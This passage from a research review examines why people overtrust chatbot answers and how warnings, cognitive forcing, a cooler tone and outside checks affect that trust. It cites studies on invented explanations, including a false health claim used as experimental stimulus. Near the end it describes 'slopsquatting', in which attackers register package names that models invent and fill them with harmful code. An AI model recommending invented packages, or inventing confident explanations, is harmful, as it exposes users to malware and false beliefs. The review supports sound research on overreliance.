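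One likely reason is that a general warning applies equally to every answer, so it doesn't help people decide which ones to check. More specific warnings look promising. In 2023 Cabrera and colleagues told people where an AI system tended to fail, which helped them catch its errors in three kinds of task. Someone asking about a late report might likewise benefit more from hearing that chatbots invent internal components of private software than from hearing that they make mistakes.

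### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people think before they can accept an AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on 199 people, using a simulated AI much simpler than a chatbot. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that contained less. In one design, they answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In the other two, they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion or click a button to see it. For comparison, people also did the task with no AI, or with the suggestion and an explanation in view from the start. The AI picked the wrong ingredient to replace in a quarter of the meals.

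| When people saw the AI's suggestion | Chose the right ingredient, all meals | Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 42% | 49% | |
| Immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| After cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The prediction was partly right. When the AI was wrong, people given cognitive forcing found the right ingredient more than three times as often as people who saw the suggestion at once, so some of the latter could evidently have judged better. But the cognitive forcing group still did much worse than people without AI, and answering first worked no better than waiting or clicking. For the complete task, which included choosing the best replacement, the drop in overreliance from 30% to 26% was not statistically significant.

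Forcing also seems to have made people less likely to choose correctly when the AI was right. Judging from the figures, they chose the right ingredient in about 67% of those meals, compared with 72% when they saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from people trusting the AI less in general. Following the AI was also fairly sensible, since it was right about 75% of the meals and people on their own were right about 42%.

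Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested the idea on longer AI output. Their 214 participants reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained errors. Some participants had to identify what each step of the plan assumed, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest got no questions. The assumptions group accepted faulty work least often, and the what-if group accepted it most often. That difference was significant, but no group differed significantly from the one that got no questions.

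Even the ranking is uncertain, because another analysis in the same paper puts the assumptions group last for accuracy, perhaps through a mistake in coding the answers. People also saw the AI's plan before they got the questions, so the experiment doesn't test whether answering the questions before seeing the plan helps.

Looking for assumptions could still help people spot invented structures. An employee who had to list the assumptions in the chatbot's answer might notice that one of them is that a retry queue exists. But a what-if question about a quieter night would make the employee reason as if the queue existed, and Koehler's review suggests that this can strengthen a belief. Nobody has tested either kind of question on an invented structure.

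Another way to make people think is to give them advice that implies an answer without stating it. Bo and colleagues tested this in a 2025 experiment with 400 people, along with a permanent disclaimer and highlighting of words with high model uncertainty. According to Blanchard and colleagues, all three reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI. In some groups, people became more confident after deciding badly.

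### A less friendly chatbot

Recent experiments varied a chatbot's manner, which doesn't directly test the prediction about ease. A direct test would make a false explanation less fluent and see whether fewer people believed it. In *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026), 477 adults were asked to try what they thought was a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared set and got false information, in a style that was more conversational for some people than for others. One reply claimed that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. McVerry quotes Liao as calling some of these claims "ridiculous", but people still found them more credible when the assistant was more conversational.

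The conversational style therefore increased trust. Liao and Sundar attribute this to people being less likely to think of the assistant as mechanical and unable to detect emotions. A chatbot can seem more human without being easier to understand, so readability may not explain the extra trust.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) compared a warm chatbot with a neutral one. The study gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions with the chatbot's answers already shown, three of which were wrong. The warm version gave the same answers but began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to explore the topic further. In the study's statistical model, warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer.

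Yazan and colleagues estimated that a chatbot's warmth had almost as large an effect when its answers were right as when they were wrong. They emphasise that only the effect on wrong answers was statistically significant, but the effect on right answers only just missed significance. Warmth probably acts as a cue that makes people more willing to accept any answer. A cooler tone might therefore protect people from some wrong answers but also make them reject some right ones.

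### Evidence from somewhere else

If a biased source is the problem, independent evidence should help, as it did when some of Theta's answers had sources beside them. Liao and Sundar let some participants check whether evidence supported the health assistant's reply. One group had to press a button to check before continuing, and another could choose whether to press it. A third group saw only an icon warning that the information might be wrong, and the rest saw neither.

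Nearly half of the people who had a choice used the check. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, so the icon alone was not enough. Those who chose to check may have been more doubtful to begin with, but the required check avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to it. A more important limit is that all the replies were false, so the experiment can't show whether people would still trust a true reply after checking it.

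Yazan and colleagues studied who checks a chatbot's answers when checking is optional. Each question came with a web search button, participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one web page that wasn't an AI tool for every one of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. People who trusted chatbots in general checked less. Participants checked about as often when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, and the chatbot's warmth made no significant difference to how often they checked.

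The view that people stop judging fits the 63 people who never looked elsewhere, but not the 82 who always did. Habitual checkers may be more common in this experiment than in the general population, since everyone had to agree to install tracking software and many people dropped out at that point.

Opening more web pages didn't make people more accurate. But Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which sources conflict, and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. One question asked when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The accepted answer was 2009. The chatbot's wrong answer was 2000, and someone checking it could easily find web pages that gave the same date. The prediction about independent evidence applies only when the other evidence doesn't contain the same mistake.

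Searching online can even make the problem worse. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024) in which it made people 18% to 22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

People who consulted more AI tools were more accurate than people who consulted fewer, and Yazan and colleagues suggest consulting several tools as a way to check a chatbot. However, people were no more accurate on the questions for which they consulted more tools than usual. Those who use several tools may just be better at answering such questions.

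Many chatbot answers give users little to check them against. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 exchanges from two collections of real chatbot conversations. In about three-quarters of them, the user was replying to something that could be checked, and 28.7% of those replies questioned or disputed it. Of the answers they were replying to, 31.9% mentioned research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. Some links may be missing from the saved conversations, and the records can't show whether people looked elsewhere before replying.

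### Better arguments and feedback

The last prediction has good support in the short term. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback made people rely less on an assistant that was always wrong, and Costello and colleagues found that GPT-4o was less persuasive about conspiracy theories when it had to be accurate. But help with particular claims may not teach people to judge new ones. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real and discussing them with an AI system. Their accuracy improved by an average of 21% with its help, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3%.

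### Checking that a thing exists

Many of these remedies encourage people to examine an explanation more closely, but a consistent explanation of a retry queue that doesn't exist may have no visible flaw. The employee needs to know whether the queue exists, but many obvious checks only test whether the explanation makes sense.

| What the employee does | What it can reveal | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
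| Rereads the answer | Whether its parts agree | Coherence |
| Asks the chatbot whether it is sure | Whether it stands by its answer | Coherence |
| Asks the chatbot for more detail | Whether it can add parts that fit | Coherence |
| Looks through the program's code | Whether it contains a queue | Existence |
| Makes a test report fail and waits for a quiet night | Whether anything runs the report again | Existence |

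Asking again in a new conversation is a better check, because invented details often change, as they did in the film experiments. A changed answer is a good reason for doubt, but a repeated answer may still be invented. In Yazan and colleagues' study, people who trusted chatbots more were more likely to use the weaker check of asking the same chatbot further questions, and less likely to look elsewhere.

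One of the six questions in that study was about a fund that doesn't exist. It asked which global investment firm had committed a $5 billion fund focused on India in 2025. The right answer was "None", and the chatbot's wrong answer was BlackRock. People were less confident about this question than any other, and their accuracy was low. To get it right, they had to reject the question's assumption that the fund existed, and checking that BlackRock is a real firm wouldn't have helped.

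Programmers can often check much more easily whether something exists. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that invented functions do less harm than other errors because running the code exposes them. The computer reports an error when it can't find the function, and the programmer can fix the code or pass the error back to the model. Willison calls this "a powerful form of fact checking for free".

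The test works only for things the code uses. Willison warns that code can run without errors and still do the wrong thing, and that neat code can give people false confidence. A false explanation of working code is even harder to catch. Suppose a chatbot repairs the sales-report script by adding a line that reruns failed reports, but says the line "wakes the scheduler". The missing report arrives, which gives the employee good reason to believe in a scheduler that doesn't exist. Running the script tests the repair but not the explanation. Similarly, Chacón Sartori's programs could get faster for reasons other than the one the model gave.

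Checking whether something exists can also mislead if somebody has created a thing with the invented name. Programmers often download packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, by name. *PackMonitor* (2026) cites an earlier study of 16 language models in which 19.7% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. An attacker can look for names that models often invent, register one and put harmful code there. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) calls this "slopsquatting". The download then works without an error, but the programmer doesn't get the package the chatbot described.

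Searching for a name has a similar weakness outside programming. Someone who looked up bixonimania in 2025 could have found two preprints and a journal article that mentioned it, but none of them described a real patient with it.
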